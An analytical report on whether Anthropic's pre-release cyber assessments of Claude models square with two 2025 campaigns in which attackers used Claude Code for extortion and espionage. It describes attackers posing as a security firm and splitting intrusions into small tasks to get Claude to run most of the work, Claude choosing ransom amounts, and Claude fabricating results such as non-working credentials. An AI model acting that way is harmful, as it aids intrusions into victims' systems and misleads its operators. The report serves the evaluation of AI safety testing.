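# Pre-deployment cyber assessments of the Claude models misused in 2025 intrusion campaigns

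## The campaigns, the assessments and the question between them

Companies that develop large AI models test them before release for dangerous abilities, including skill at breaking into computer systems. Anthropic, the US company behind the Claude models, publishes an account of its tests with each new model. In 2025 it also published accounts of two campaigns in which outsiders had used Claude to break into organisations. A criminal ran one for money, and a group that Anthropic linked to the Chinese state ran the other to collect intelligence. The test results are hard to reconcile with the campaign accounts, which raises the question of how far anyone can rely on pre-release cyber tests.

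The assessments and the campaigns are hardest to reconcile in September 2025. Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 29 September. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for the model reported feedback from red-teamers, specialists who probe a system as an adversary would, that the model was "unable to conduct mostly-autonomous or advanced cyber operations". About two weeks before the release, the company's investigators had detected an espionage campaign. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), published in November, estimated that Claude had carried out 80 to 90% of the tactical work. Sonnet 4.5 was not yet out when the campaign was detected, so the attackers must have used a Claude model already on the market. An older model therefore seems to have done in the field what testers believed a newer and generally stronger one could not do.

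Anthropic did not regard its models as poor at cyber work in general. Days after the release, its *Building AI for cyber defenders* (2025) described AI models as useful for security tasks in practice and wrote of an inflection point. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), Anthropic's threat report from September 2026, found that the way of working behind the espionage campaign had spread to every class of attacker the company had investigated.

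### The two campaigns

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (August 2025) describes the criminal operation, which it labels GTG-2002 (GTG stands for Generative Threat Group). One person used Claude Code, a tool that lets Claude write and run code from a terminal, in attacks that may have affected 17 or more organisations within about a month, including government bodies, healthcare providers, emergency services and religious institutions. The criminal stole data and threatened to publish it, rather than encrypting the victims' machines as a ransomware gang would. The demands ranged from $75,000 to $500,000 and were occasionally higher. Claude helped with the break-ins and made some of the decisions, such as which data to take and how much money to demand. Anthropic concluded that a lone operator could now have the effect of a whole criminal team.

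The espionage campaign, GTG-1002, targeted about 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions. The group had written software that broke an attack into small technical tasks and passed them to several copies of Claude Code, and its operators told the model that it was working for a legitimate security firm. People chose the targets and approved the main steps. Anthropic's shorter summary, *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), puts the human part at perhaps four to six critical decisions for each target. Anthropic estimated from the pace, volume and pattern of requests that Claude did 80 to 90% of the work, but this figure does not measure how difficult that work was. Claude also overstated its results and sometimes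 made them up, for instance by reporting credentials that did not work, so the operators had to check its output.

### The stages of an intrusion

Most break-ins at large organisations pass through a similar series of stages, which security specialists call the kill chain. An attacker who wants a hospital's patient records, for example, begins with reconnaissance, which means listing the hospital's machines reachable from the internet and the software they run. The attacker then looks for a weakness, such as an unpatched server or a reused password, and checks that it offers a way in. Exploiting that weakness gives the attacker initial access, usually control of a single machine with nothing valuable on it.

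From that machine, the attacker gathers passwords, keys and certificates (credentials) and tries to obtain an account with wider rights (privilege escalation). The attacker uses those credentials to move from one machine to the next (lateral movement) until reaching the database with the records. Many attackers also leave a hidden way back in (persistence). The attacker then finds and sorts the data worth taking (collection) and copies it to an outside machine (exfiltration). Afterward, a criminal writes a ransom demand, while an intelligence service may hand its access to another team, as Anthropic believes GTG-1002 did.

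The chain matters for testing because errors along it compound. If a model has a 90% chance of succeeding at each of six stages and gets only one try at each, it will complete the whole sequence about 53% of the time (0.9⁶ ≈ 0.53). A person who steps in at the failed stage, or software that retries it, can raise that figure considerably. A model that cannot complete an intrusion alone may therefore still do most of the work in a successful one.

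### Who tests, when, and what the public sees

A developer publishes a system card with a model to report the model's safety tests and the decision to release it. The card for Sonnet 4.5 is about 150 pages long, with a 14-page chapter on cyber capabilities. A system card's conclusion about a dangerous ability is a pre-deployment verdict, as is a government institute's conclusion from its own tests before release.

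Anthropic tests its models under its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), a public commitment to strengthen safeguards as models grow more capable. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), version 2.2, took effect on 14 May 2025 and governed the assessments discussed here. The latest revision, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), is version 3.1. The 2025 policy used AI Safety Levels (ASLs), numbered sets of protections against the misuse and theft of a model. ASL-2 was the baseline, and a model needed ASL-3 if it reached a stated capability threshold or if Anthropic could not show that it was safely below it. In May 2025, Anthropic released the less capable Claude Sonnet 4 at ASL-2 and Claude Opus 4 at ASL-3. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for the two models, Opus 4 was released at ASL-3 because the company could not rule out that it had passed the threshold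 for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

Hacking had no such threshold. Anthropic listed "cyber operations" as a capability still under study and committed to testing for it before or after release. So no cyber score would have automatically moved a model to a higher level, and the ASL-3 label on Opus 4, and later on Sonnet 4.5, is not a finding about hacking ability.

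Anthropic says that in a full assessment, its Frontier Red Team tests the model and writes a report. A separate team, Alignment Stress Testing, then criticises the report, and the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide on the safety level. Testing begins during training and covers several intermediate versions of the model. These include "helpful-only" versions, which lack the training that makes Claude refuse harmful requests, because a refusal could hide an ability. Anthropic then takes every version's scores into account.

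Sonnet 4.5 went through a lighter procedure that relied mainly on automated tests. The policy called for a full assessment only if a model was "notably more capable" than the last one to undergo it, which meant either a fourfold rise in effective compute (a measure that combines computing power with better algorithms) or six months of accumulated improvements in fine-tuning and similar techniques. Anthropic judged that Sonnet 4.5 did not meet this threshold.

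Outside organizations do part of the assessment work. Irregular, a security firm formerly called Pattern Labs, developed 23 challenges with Anthropic for the Sonnet 4.5 assessment. Irregular's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 Cybersecurity Capabilities Evaluation* says these include simulated network attacks and the discovery and exploitation of software flaws. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University worked with Anthropic on larger simulated networks. Two government bodies, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US AI Safety Institute, which became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in mid-2025, tested Opus 4 before its release. They were also to receive the internal capabilities report with minimal redactions, while the public gets the system card.

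### What the tests consist of

The most common test is the capture-the-flag challenge (CTF), a security puzzle in which the solver must exploit a weakness to obtain a hidden string of text, called the flag. A tester might set up a small web shop with a faulty login page and put the flag where only the shop's administrator can read it, so a solver who retrieves it has got past the login. Anthropic's cyber evaluations began with CTFs in February 2025, according to the company's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). Anthropic ran an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, on Cybench, a public set of 40 CTFs from four competitions.

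CTF scores depend on how many attempts the tester allows. The single-attempt success rate is pass@1, and pass@k is the share of challenges that the model solves at least once in k attempts. A model with a one-in-ten chance at a challenge will solve it at least once in 30 independent attempts about 96% of the time. Whether that counts as being able to solve it depends on whether the attacker can keep retrying undetected or would set off an alarm with the first mistake.

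A cyber range comes closer to a real intrusion. It is a simulated network in which the model has to carry out an attack with several steps. Anthropic used ranges of 25 to 50 machines. In one of them, which had 30 machines with 15 web servers running vulnerable software, the model had to break in, explore the network and copy out the valuable files.

In both kinds of test, the model works through a harness, the software that gives it tools and memory and runs it in a loop. For the CTFs, Anthropic's harness was a code editor and terminal sessions on a machine with standard security tools. On the ranges, Anthropic gave Opus 4 a specialised attack harness called Incalmo, but gave Sonnet 4.5 only a command line. The software that GTG-1002 wrote around Claude Code was also a harness, designed for live targets.

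The harness is one part of elicitation, the effort evaluators make to draw out a model's best performance. Other parts include the number of attempts and the amount of text the model may process. Anthropic got a higher score from Claude Sonnet 4 on CyberGym, a benchmark that tests whether models can reproduce known flaws in real software, than the researchers who created the benchmark did. It attributed the difference to a better harness and looser limits on text. A low score can therefore reflect a weak model or weak elicitation. Anthropic recognised this problem in its 2025 policy, in which it undertook to consider what a realistic attacker could gain from custom software, fine-tuning and expert prompting.

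Scores measure what a model can do on its own, but the danger depends on what people achieve with it. Uplift is the difference between what an attacker achieves with the model and what the same attacker would achieve without it. Anthropic looks for it in the speed, scale and depth of an operation. A criminal who could break into two companies a month by hand and breaks into ten with Claude has gained uplift in scale, even if the criminal had the skill to break into any of the ten without it.

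To judge whether a given amount of uplift is dangerous, assessors need a threat model, a stated account of who would do what harm with the model's help. Anthropic applied three to Sonnet 4.5. One covers a dramatic rise in lesser attacks, such as ransomware against small and medium-sized firms. Another covers attacks with severe consequences by unsophisticated groups, and the third covers such attacks by the most advanced attackers, including states. Anthropic used all three to detect risks of very large and possibly catastrophic harm. The same test result can be alarming under one threat model and unimportant under another.

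### Three candidate answers

The tests may have measured different skills from those used in the campaigns, which could explain the gap between the verdicts and the campaigns. A hard CTF tests whether a solver can crack a difficult puzzle. GTG-1002 relied overwhelmingly on freely available security tools, and Claude's work was largely to run them, read the output and keep many attacks going at once. A model could do that work very well even if it failed the hardest puzzles.

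The assessments may also have underestimated capability. Even if the tests covered the right tasks, the evaluators may have got less out of the model than a determined group with its own harness could. Anthropic wrote in the Sonnet 4.5 card that looser limits, better harnesses and repeated trials might already yield performance that existing tests did not fully capture.

The verdicts may instead have been broadly right. The cards' main conclusion was that the models could not bring about catastrophe. The campaigns did real damage, but people directed both of them, and most of GTG-1002's roughly 30 targets do not appear among the confirmed intrusions. On this reading, the public mistook a narrow statement about extreme harm for a general statement that Claude could not hack.

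These answers can all be true, because a verdict combines claims about the model's abilities, the attackers who might use it and the harm that would result. If a better harness would have doubled Claude's success on the ranges, the assessment underestimated its abilities. The ranges might also have left out the work of managing 30 targets in parallel, and so measured something different from what the attackers did. The conclusion that catastrophe was unlikely might still hold despite both faults.

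The answers conflict where they concern the same claim. The red-teamers' remark about mostly autonomous operations is only about ability. If GTG-1002 was such an operation, the remark was wrong however little damage was done, at least for a model with a purpose-built harness and occasional human approval. The card's wider conclusion, that current models could not substantially increase the number or scale of cyber catastrophes, could still be right.

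The comparison must therefore start with the identity of the model, because a score for one Claude model is weak evidence about another, and Claude Code can run on several of them. It then covers the exact wording of each verdict, the scores behind it and the results of the government institutes. An assessor can then reconstruct what Claude did in each campaign and match those steps to the tasks in the tests. This matching must come before any claim that the tests underestimated the models, because a low score on a task the attackers never needed does not explain their success. The last step is to check whether the harm stayed within the limits stated in the verdicts.

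## Establishing which Claude model each campaign used

Both of Anthropic's threat reports name Claude Code as the attackers' tool, but it works with several models, and neither report names the one used. Release dates narrow the choice considerably, since outsiders could not ordinarily use a model before Anthropic released it.

### The release calendar

Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 3.7 in February 2025, together with a preview of Claude Code. Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 followed on 22 May, Claude Opus 4.1 on 5 August and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 29 September. Opus is the larger and more expensive line, and Sonnet is the mid-sized one. At launch, Anthropic described Opus 4 as generally stronger than Sonnet 4.

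Older models stayed available after each of these launches, so a model's release date establishes only the earliest day an attacker could have used it.

### Dating the extortion campaign

Anthropic's dates for GTG-2002, the data-extortion operation, are hard to reconcile. In its report of 27 August, Anthropic wrote that it had "recently disrupted" the operation and counted the victims "in just the last month". Counted back from publication, that month begins in late July. In its November report, Anthropic dated the same findings to June 2025.

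Most likely, investigators wrote up the case when they found it in June, and "the last month" still referred to that time when the report was published in August. Anthropic may instead have identified the criminal in June while the intrusions continued for some weeks. This is possible because the August report does not date the account bans, but it would mean that Anthropic left a known extortionist active for much of the summer.

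If the operation took place around June, the main candidates are Sonnet 4 and Opus 4. Sonnet 3.7 is less likely, and how plausible it is depends on the day Anthropic identified the operation. If that day was 30 June, the preceding month falls entirely after the launch of the Claude 4 models. If it was 1 June, the month began around 1 May, and Sonnet 3.7 was the newest Claude model for the first three weeks. Opus 4.1 is a candidate only if the criminal was still active after 5 August.

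### Dating the espionage campaign

The dates for GTG-1002 are more precise. Anthropic detected the campaign in mid-September and spent the next ten days mapping it, banning accounts as it found them. Logan Graham, who heads Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, told Congress on 17 December 2025 that the company had detected the campaign within two weeks of the attackers' first confirmed offensive activity (House Committee on Homeland Security, *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape*, 2026). That places the activity no earlier than about the start of September. MITRE, a US non-profit that catalogues hacking groups and their methods, also dates the campaign to September.

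These dates confirm that Sonnet 4.5 came out too late to have been used in the activity Anthropic detected. If Anthropic detected the campaign on 15 September, its ten-day investigation ended around the 25th, four days before the launch. An investigation that began on the 19th or later would have overlapped with the launch, but the attack that prompted it would still have come first. The group could have opened new accounts in October and used Sonnet 4.5 unnoticed, and Anthropic has published no evidence either way.

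Among his reasons for linking the group to the Chinese state, Graham testified that its operators kept to the Chinese workday, including lunch breaks, and observed Chinese national holidays. The holidays do not fit September well, because China had no public holiday in 2025 between the end of the Dragon Boat Festival on 2 June and National Day on 1 October. Investigators may have examined older traces, such as earlier use of the same accounts or network, or they may have watched the group after the bans. Graham may also have been speaking loosely. If the group was already using Claude in early June, it could have built part of its attack software with a model older than Opus 4.1, but that would not change which models were on sale during the attacks.

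Opus 4.1, Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 were all available throughout the confirmed activity, which began about four weeks after Opus 4.1 was released. Sonnet 3.7 was also still available, but a well-resourced group had little reason to choose it when Sonnet 4 cost the same.

| Model | Release in 2025 | GTG-2002 | GTG-1002, detected activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 3.7 | February | Possible if some intrusions came before 22 May | Available but unlikely |
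| Sonnet 4 | 22 May | Main candidate | Main candidate |
| Opus 4 | 22 May | Main candidate | Possible, though Opus 4.1 had succeeded it |
| Opus 4.1 | 5 August | Only if intrusions continued into August | Main candidate |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 29 September | Excluded | Excluded |

### Which models Claude Code offered

An attacker's subscription plan can narrow the list further. According to Anthropic's *Using Claude Code with your Pro or Max Plan*, a help page from the months when Opus 4 was current, Pro subscribers could use Sonnet 4 in Claude Code but not Opus 4, while Max subscribers could switch between the two. An attacker who relied on a Pro subscription in June was therefore very probably using Sonnet 4.

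Anthropic's *Available models*, documentation online in August 2025, explains that the default model depended on account type and that Claude Code automatically switched certain Max users from Opus to Sonnet when they reached a usage threshold. Anthropic estimated that subscribers to the largest plan, at $200 a month, could send Claude Code roughly 200 to 800 prompts every five hours. The upper figure is fewer than three prompts a minute, while GTG-1002 at its peak sustained several operations per second. The two rates are not directly comparable, because one prompt can set off many operations, but a campaign at that pace would probably have used up a single subscriber's Opus allowance quickly. The attackers could have delayed this by spreading the work across the many accounts that Graham described to the House Committee on Homeland Security.

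The attackers may not have used subscriptions at all. VentureBeat, a technology news site that interviewed Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, Jacob Klein, reported that GTG-1002 needed only access to Claude's API and freely available tools. Developers use the API to connect their own software to a model, and they pay by the amount of text it processes. API customers can choose among the models on sale, so the limits of the Pro and Max plans would not have applied. Anthropic mentions several banned accounts in its description of the GTG-2002 case but does not say what kind they were.

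Under the access rules, Sonnet 4 is a more plausible candidate than the scale of the campaigns might suggest, but either attacker could still have used Opus.

### What Anthropic has disclosed since

Anthropic does not appear to have publicly named the model in the year since the November report. At the hearing, Graham referred to "Claude" and "the model" without giving a version. In written testimony to the House Committee on Homeland Security, Graham suggested that the attackers had probably chosen Claude for its coding ability and its capacity to carry out long tasks, and wrote that they had misused an American model because Anthropic's technology was the state of the art. Both remarks fit Opus 4.1, the strongest Claude model then on sale. The second would fit Sonnet 4 equally well, because it was part of an argument about keeping advanced chips from China that contrasted American and Chinese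 AI.

In September 2026, Anthropic disclosed that the attackers it had disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026 had used Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. They had not used its more powerful Fable and Mythos models, except in one case of illicit distillation, which means training another model on Claude's output. Both 2025 campaigns took place before that period. Anthropic mentioned the November case in the same report, but again did not name the model.

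Anthropic very probably knows which model each campaign used, because it charges API customers by model and its records should show which one each account called. For a separate analysis published in 2026, it also wrote a summary of each of 832 accounts it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, a period that covers both campaigns. Publishing the model versions for the accounts involved in GTG-2002 and GTG-1002 would settle the question without giving future attackers much help.

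### Why the model's identity matters

Anthropic assessed some of the candidate models more closely than others. Opus 4 received the most scrutiny, including the government tests before its release. Sonnet 4 was covered by the same system card but released at the lower safety level. Anthropic released Opus 4.1 less than three months after Opus 4, before the policy's six-month trigger for a new full assessment, and documented it in an addendum to the May system card. If the extortionist used Sonnet 3.7 for some of the intrusions, the relevant assessment for those intrusions is the one from February.

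The implications of a finding that "the assessment missed something" therefore depend on the model. If GTG-1002 used Opus 4, the finding calls into question the most thorough of these assessments, along with whatever the government testers concluded. If it used Opus 4.1, the problem might be the lighter testing of an incremental release, and repeating more of the tests for each update might be enough to fix it. If it used Sonnet 4, the finding would be most troubling for Anthropic's later verdicts, because it would show that a mid-sized model could already do this work in early September, and stronger models could presumably do at least as much.

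The older model's identity also affects how much the campaign counts against the red-teamers' remark that Sonnet 4.5 could not conduct mostly autonomous operations. The campaign contradicts the remark only if Sonnet 4.5 could do whatever the older model did. This is a safe assumption for Sonnet 4, Sonnet 4.5's direct predecessor. It is a little less safe for Opus 4.1, because a newer mid-sized model can beat an older large one on most tests and still do worse at some tasks.

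### If the attackers used several models

Either attacker could have used more than one model. Claude Code let users switch models mid-session, and its "opusplan" setting used Opus to plan a task and Sonnet to carry it out. Users could also choose a model at startup, so software like GTG-1002's could have run different instances of Claude Code on different models. An attacker on a Max plan might also have switched models unintentionally when the Opus allowance ran out.

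A combination of models can perform much better than the model used most. Suppose, with invented figures, that an intrusion has nine easy steps and one hard one, and the attacker gets one try at each. Sonnet and Opus each succeed at any easy step 98% of the time, but Sonnet succeeds at the hard step 20% of the time and Opus 60%. Sonnet alone then completes the intrusion about 17% of the time (0.98⁹ × 0.2). If the attacker uses Opus for only the hard step, the figure rises to 50% (0.98⁹ × 0.6), the same as for Opus alone, although Sonnet still does nine of the ten steps. An assessor who compared the campaign with Sonnet's test scores because Sonnet did most of the steps would wrongly conclude that the tests had badly underestimated Sonnet.

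The same difficulty applies to Anthropic's estimate of 80 to 90% for the espionage campaign. The estimate covers Claude as a whole, and nobody can divide it among models without the company's records. Anthropic also acknowledged that it could see only the use of Claude. If GTG-1002 passed some tasks to another company's model, the evidence does not cover those tasks, and Anthropic could not have anticipated the combination in any Claude system card.

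Anthropic has not disclosed which model the GTG-1002 attackers used, but an assessor can still make the comparison by checking whether each conclusion holds for both Sonnet 4, the weakest of the likely candidates, and Opus 4.1, the strongest. A conclusion that holds for both does not depend on which one the attackers used, while one that holds only for Opus 4.1 assumes that they used that model.

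## Stating what each system card concluded

Anthropic published a system card or an addendum with each Claude release discussed here. Three cover models that the attackers may have used: Sonnet 3.7, Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 (in one document), and Opus 4.1. The fourth covers Sonnet 4.5, which came out too late to be used in either campaign, but Anthropic worded one conclusion in it to cover all current AI models. Anthropic did not conclude in any of the four that Claude could not help people break into organisations. Its firmest conclusions were about catastrophe, and Sonnet 4.5 was the only model that it said could not run an operation mostly by itself.

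### Hacking in the Responsible Scaling Policy

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) set capability thresholds for only two risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, and AI that automates AI research. Hacking was the only entry on a separate list of capabilities still under study.

The policy defined this capability, "Cyber Operations", as the ability to "significantly enhance or automate sophisticated destructive cyber attacks". Its examples were finding chains of previously unknown flaws, developing complex malware and orchestrating extensive, hard-to-detect intrusions. A model could help a criminal do great damage by breaking into hundreds of poorly defended small firms with ordinary tools, without clearly meeting this definition.

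Besides testing for cyber capabilities, Anthropic committed to consult experts and to document notable results alongside its internal capability reports. It also committed to consider limiting advanced cyber capabilities to certain users or releasing them in phases. It left open whether a cyber threshold was necessary, partly because the same capabilities might help defenders. Because no safety level had a cyber threshold, Anthropic based the cyber conclusions in the system cards on its own judgement.

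Anthropic released Sonnet 3.7 under version 2.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, and its summaries of versions 2.1 and 2.2 list no change to how the policy treats hacking. The thresholds in *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July 2026, concern chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI systems and automated research.

### What the ASL-3 safeguards on Opus 4 were for

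The CBRN evidence that led Anthropic to give Opus 4 ASL-3 safeguards was largely biological. Opus 4 did better than earlier models on tasks about acquiring viruses, and expert red-teamers found its behaviour more concerning.

When Anthropic announced the safeguards, it described the restrictions on use as "narrowly focused" on CBRN weapons and wrote that they did not aim to address unrelated issues. The main restriction was a set of classifiers, AI systems that monitor requests and answers in real time and block a narrow class of CBRN information. Separate measures protected the model's weights, the numbers that encode what it has learned, from theft. Neither the restrictions nor the security measures were meant to stop a customer from using Claude Code to attack someone else's network.

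The ASL-3 measures gave Opus 4 additional barriers to information about weapons that Sonnet 4 lacked, but none designed against hacking. According to Anthropic's *System Card Addendum* (2025) for Opus 4.1, the company dealt with malicious coding requests by training its models to refuse them, monitoring use after release and banning accounts. It took these steps for Sonnet 4, Opus 4 and Opus 4.1.

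### The threat models

In February, Anthropic's *Claude 3.7 Sonnet System Card* gave one main threat model for cyber risks below the "ASL-4" level, in which Claude helps unsophisticated non-state attackers substantially increase the scale of cyberattacks or carry out destructive ones more often. Anthropic was unsure whether even this would be a catastrophic risk.

By May, Anthropic had a more detailed account, which used the names of its safety levels to describe two degrees of danger from hacking. Here, "ASL-3" means the ability to give substantial uplift to unsophisticated attackers or to scale up the work of elite ones. This usage is unrelated to the safeguards on Opus 4.

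Anthropic described two "ASL-3" scenarios. In one, attackers carry out somewhat more attacks of a known type that can cause economic catastrophe. The model could contribute to this by helping low-level groups attack poorly defended targets, or by letting elite groups run many operations in parallel, possibly with a harness designed by experts. In the other, unsophisticated attackers launch far more small attacks.

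In Anthropic's account, small attacks matter because their costs add up. Anthropic estimated that an average attack on a large company causes between a few million and tens of millions of dollars in damage, and that cyberattacks directly cost $100 billion to $1 trillion a year in total. If the total were $500 billion and rose in proportion to the number of attacks, a 20% increase in attacks would cost another $100 billion a year. Anthropic thought the main barrier to such an increase was the difficulty of automating or speeding up the attacks.

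A model at "ASL-4" enables states with few resources to operate like the best advanced persistent threats (APTs), the highly skilled, well-funded groups behind the most sophisticated intrusions. It might also let existing expert groups and state programmes expand massively. Anthropic expected this danger to come mainly from expert or superhuman skill at finding new flaws and writing code to exploit them.

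A state group that used Claude to run more intrusions at once could fall under either level. "ASL-3" includes elite attackers who run significantly more operations in parallel, and "ASL-4" includes state-level attackers who massively scale up their operations, but Anthropic gave no number to separate the two.

In August, Anthropic briefly restated both levels in the addendum for Opus 4.1. The short version of "ASL-3" omits the scenario of many more small attacks, but Anthropic referred readers to the May card for the full threat models.

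Anthropic dropped the level names from its three threat models for Sonnet 4.5 and noted the capabilities a model would need for each.

| Threat model for Sonnet 4.5 | Nearest equivalent in the Claude 4 card | What the model would need |
|---|---|---|
| More high-consequence attacks by less sophisticated attackers outside government | First "ASL-3" scenario, without the elite groups | Substantial automation of most of the kill chain |
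| Dramatically more small attacks, such as ransomware against small and medium-sized firms | Second "ASL-3" scenario | Substantial reconnaissance and automation, and sometimes fairly sophisticated malicious code |
| More numerous or more damaging attacks by the most advanced groups, including states | "ASL-4", with the elite groups from "ASL-3" | Very high sophistication, though perhaps in only a small part of the attack |

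The last row affects how to read any figure for the share of an attack that a model carried out. Anthropic recognised that a model might give an advanced group uplift while doing a smaller share of the work. A state group may gain more from a model that finds one flaw its own experts missed than from one that does nine-tenths of the routine work. But the share matters a great deal for an unskilled criminal, who cannot fill in the missing steps.

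### The wording of the verdicts

In the February card, Anthropic came closest to an overall verdict on cyber risk when it wrote that Sonnet 3.7 "demonstrates limited capability in autonomous network operations". It based this conclusion on the model's failure to solve any of four challenges involving several connected machines. Anthropic added that the model might succeed with more detailed step-by-step guidance, so the conclusion applies to the model working alone. Anthropic did not run its hardest challenges on Sonnet 3.7 because the model had not succeeded widely enough at medium difficulty.

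Based on the evaluation results, Anthropic concluded in May that Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 "do not demonstrate catastrophically risky capabilities in the cyber domain". It also reported that a Claude model had solved a network challenge without assistance for the first time, which it considered in line with general progress in coding and long tasks.

The verdict has less support for Sonnet 4 than for Opus 4. Anthropic named network challenges and tests on larger simulated networks, where the model worked through the Incalmo attack harness, as its key indicators of catastrophic risk. It did not run Sonnet 4 on the larger networks, which it called its most realistic assessment of autonomous operations. If either campaign used Sonnet 4, Anthropic had cleared the model involved without that assessment.

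Anthropic wrote in May that consistent success at exploiting insecure software on a remote server was "likely a minimum requirement for models to meaningfully assist in cyber operations". In its tests of this skill, Opus 4 solved five of nine challenges and Sonnet 4 solved three. Anthropic did not conclude that neither model could give an attacker meaningful help, though this much broader verdict would seem to follow. In the same chapter, it wrote that a model could provide meaningful uplift in attacks on web applications even with moderate success rates. Evidence that Claude helped an attacker would count against the premise that consistent success is required, but it would not contradict Anthropic's actual verdict.

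For Opus 4.1, Anthropic reported "incremental improvements" in cyber tests and gave no separate verdict on the risk. It stated that the model's capabilities "remain below ASL-4 thresholds in all evaluated domains", which included cyber. Since there was no formal cyber threshold, this can only mean that Opus 4.1 fell short of the "ASL-4" danger described in May. The statement does not establish whether the model had reached "ASL-3" in hacking.

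The evidence for Opus 4.1 was also limited. Anthropic ran only the automated tests from part of its cyber suite and arranged no new government testing, because it judged the model not notably more capable than Opus 4. It considered the outside assessments of Opus 4 still relevant. The August conclusion about Opus 4.1 therefore depends heavily on the May conclusion about Opus 4, and any error in the earlier one would probably have carried over.

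Anthropic drew its strongest conclusions about Sonnet 4.5. It called the model "very unlikely to enable catastrophic cyber operations" in a passage that also mentions its tests of safeguards against misuse, so this judgement may rest partly on those safeguards. Its second conclusion was about capability alone: it believed that current AI models, including Sonnet 4.5, lacked the capabilities "to substantially increase the number or scale of cyber-enabled catastrophic events".

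The phrase "current AI models" makes that conclusion unusually broad. It covers Sonnet 4, Opus 4 and Opus 4.1, all available at the time, so an assessor can compare the conclusion with what GTG-1002 did without knowing which model the group used. It also covers other companies' models, although the evidence Anthropic published came from tests of Claude.

Anthropic based its conclusion about Sonnet 4.5's autonomy on feedback from red-teamers and results from five simulated networks. The red-teamers' qualitative feedback "suggested" that the model could not conduct mostly autonomous or advanced operations, but Anthropic gave no details of what they had tried. On the simulated networks, no model obtained any critical asset. Anthropic took these failures as a sign of a "critical gap" in Sonnet 4.5's ability to carry out mostly autonomous operations from start to finish.

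Anthropic did not say how much human involvement an operation can have and still be "mostly autonomous". The phrase could mean that the model gets from the first scan to the stolen data with hardly any help, or that it does most of the work while people approve the main steps. GTG-1002 fits the second description better. The red-teamers also ruled out "advanced" operations, so a largely autonomous campaign with simple methods would contradict only the part of their remark about autonomy.

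The autonomy conclusion also supports the one about catastrophe, because Anthropic wrote that the gap significantly reduced the risk of catastrophic harm. If the gap was smaller than Anthropic thought, the conclusion about catastrophe would have less support. It could still be true, because the model's failure on the hardest challenges separately supports it.

### Four claims that need different evidence

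Readers of the cards can easily confuse four claims. One is that a model has no catastrophic capability. Only a catastrophe, or strong evidence that the model could cause one, would contradict that claim. Another is that a model gives no substantial uplift. If a lone criminal did the work of a team with a model's help, that would be evidence against this second claim, even if the total damage were modest.

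The claim that a model cannot operate mostly autonomously is about how much it can do without people, regardless of the harm. Deciding that a model needs no stronger safeguards requires judging both what it can do and how well the existing safeguards work.

Any one of these claims can be false while the others are true. A model that sorts stolen files fast enough for an extortionist to handle ten victims instead of two gives substantial uplift, but the extortionist may still direct every step, and the harm is far from catastrophic. Another model might break into a badly configured server without any help but offer a skilled attacker nothing new.

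| Card | No catastrophic capability | No substantial uplift | No mostly autonomous operation | No stronger safeguards needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 3.7 | Not stated for cyber | Not stated | "Limited capability" when working alone | ASL-2 sufficient |
| Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 | Stated for both | Not stated | Not stated | ASL-2 sufficient for Sonnet 4; ASL-3 adopted for Opus 4, ASL-4 ruled out |
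| Opus 4.1 | Only as "below ASL-4" | Not stated | Not stated | ASL-3 kept, no need for ASL-4 |
| Sonnet 4.5 | Stated, for all current models | Stated only for catastrophic events | Stated | ASL-3 adopted, no need for ASL-4 |

The decisions in the last column were based on thresholds for risks other than hacking, so none of them is a finding that Anthropic's protections against hacking were adequate.

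The uplift column is the hardest to fill in, because Anthropic did not make clear whether many small attacks together count as a catastrophe. In May it included a large rise in small attacks among its threat models, which suggests that the catastrophe verdict ruled out such a rise. But in the same chapter it described ransomware attacks as "sub-catastrophic", which suggests that the verdict did not cover them. A criminal's use of Claude to carry out many more attacks would be some evidence against the verdict only if the verdict covered small attacks.

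The Sonnet 4.5 card has a similar ambiguity. Anthropic included a surge in ransomware among the dangers it was monitoring for very large, possibly catastrophic consequences, but the card's conclusion refers to catastrophic "events", and a thousand separate ransomware attacks are not obviously one event. The narrower reading, which excludes such attacks, fits the wording of both cards better. It also makes the verdicts easier to defend but less informative, because they then don't cover the kind of crime most organisations are likely to face.

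### What Anthropic predicted

The February card contains the forecast closest to what happened. With the Incalmo harness, Sonnet 3.7 extracted all the target data in two of three large simulated networks. Anthropic called the result "a foreshadowing of the role these models may soon play" in cyber offence and defence, but did not see it as a sign of immediate harm because the harness did not yet work outside those scenarios. About seven months later, GTG-1002 was running Claude through its own harness against live targets.

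Anthropic also wrote in February that its next model had a substantial probability of needing ASL-3 safeguards. It based this forecast on CBRN tests, not cyber tests, and adopted the safeguards for Opus 4 three months later.

In May, Anthropic expected cyber capabilities to keep improving in future model generations, but did not say how fast or in what respect. The August addendum contains no forecast. In September, Anthropic wrote that further improvement could come "potentially quite quickly", and pointed out that only seven months separated Sonnet 3.7 from Sonnet 4.5. It also expected specialised harnesses to become less necessary as models improved, which would make the models' cyber skills easier to apply widely.

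These forecasts show that Anthropic expected the risk to grow. But GTG-1002 used a model that was already on sale, so the forecasts do not excuse a mistaken assessment of that model.

### The timing of the Sonnet 4.5 card

Anthropic published the Sonnet 4.5 system card after it detected GTG-1002 but before it disclosed this publicly in November. Its ten-day investigation was over or well advanced by the day of the release.

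Anthropic does not mention the campaign in the card's chapter on cyber capabilities, its tests of malicious use of Claude Code, or its cyber assessment under the scaling policy. The only later change listed in the card, dated 10 October, corrects an author's name in a footnote. The published grounds for the verdict are test results and the red-teamers' feedback. Anthropic has not said whether the people who reached the verdict knew about the investigation.

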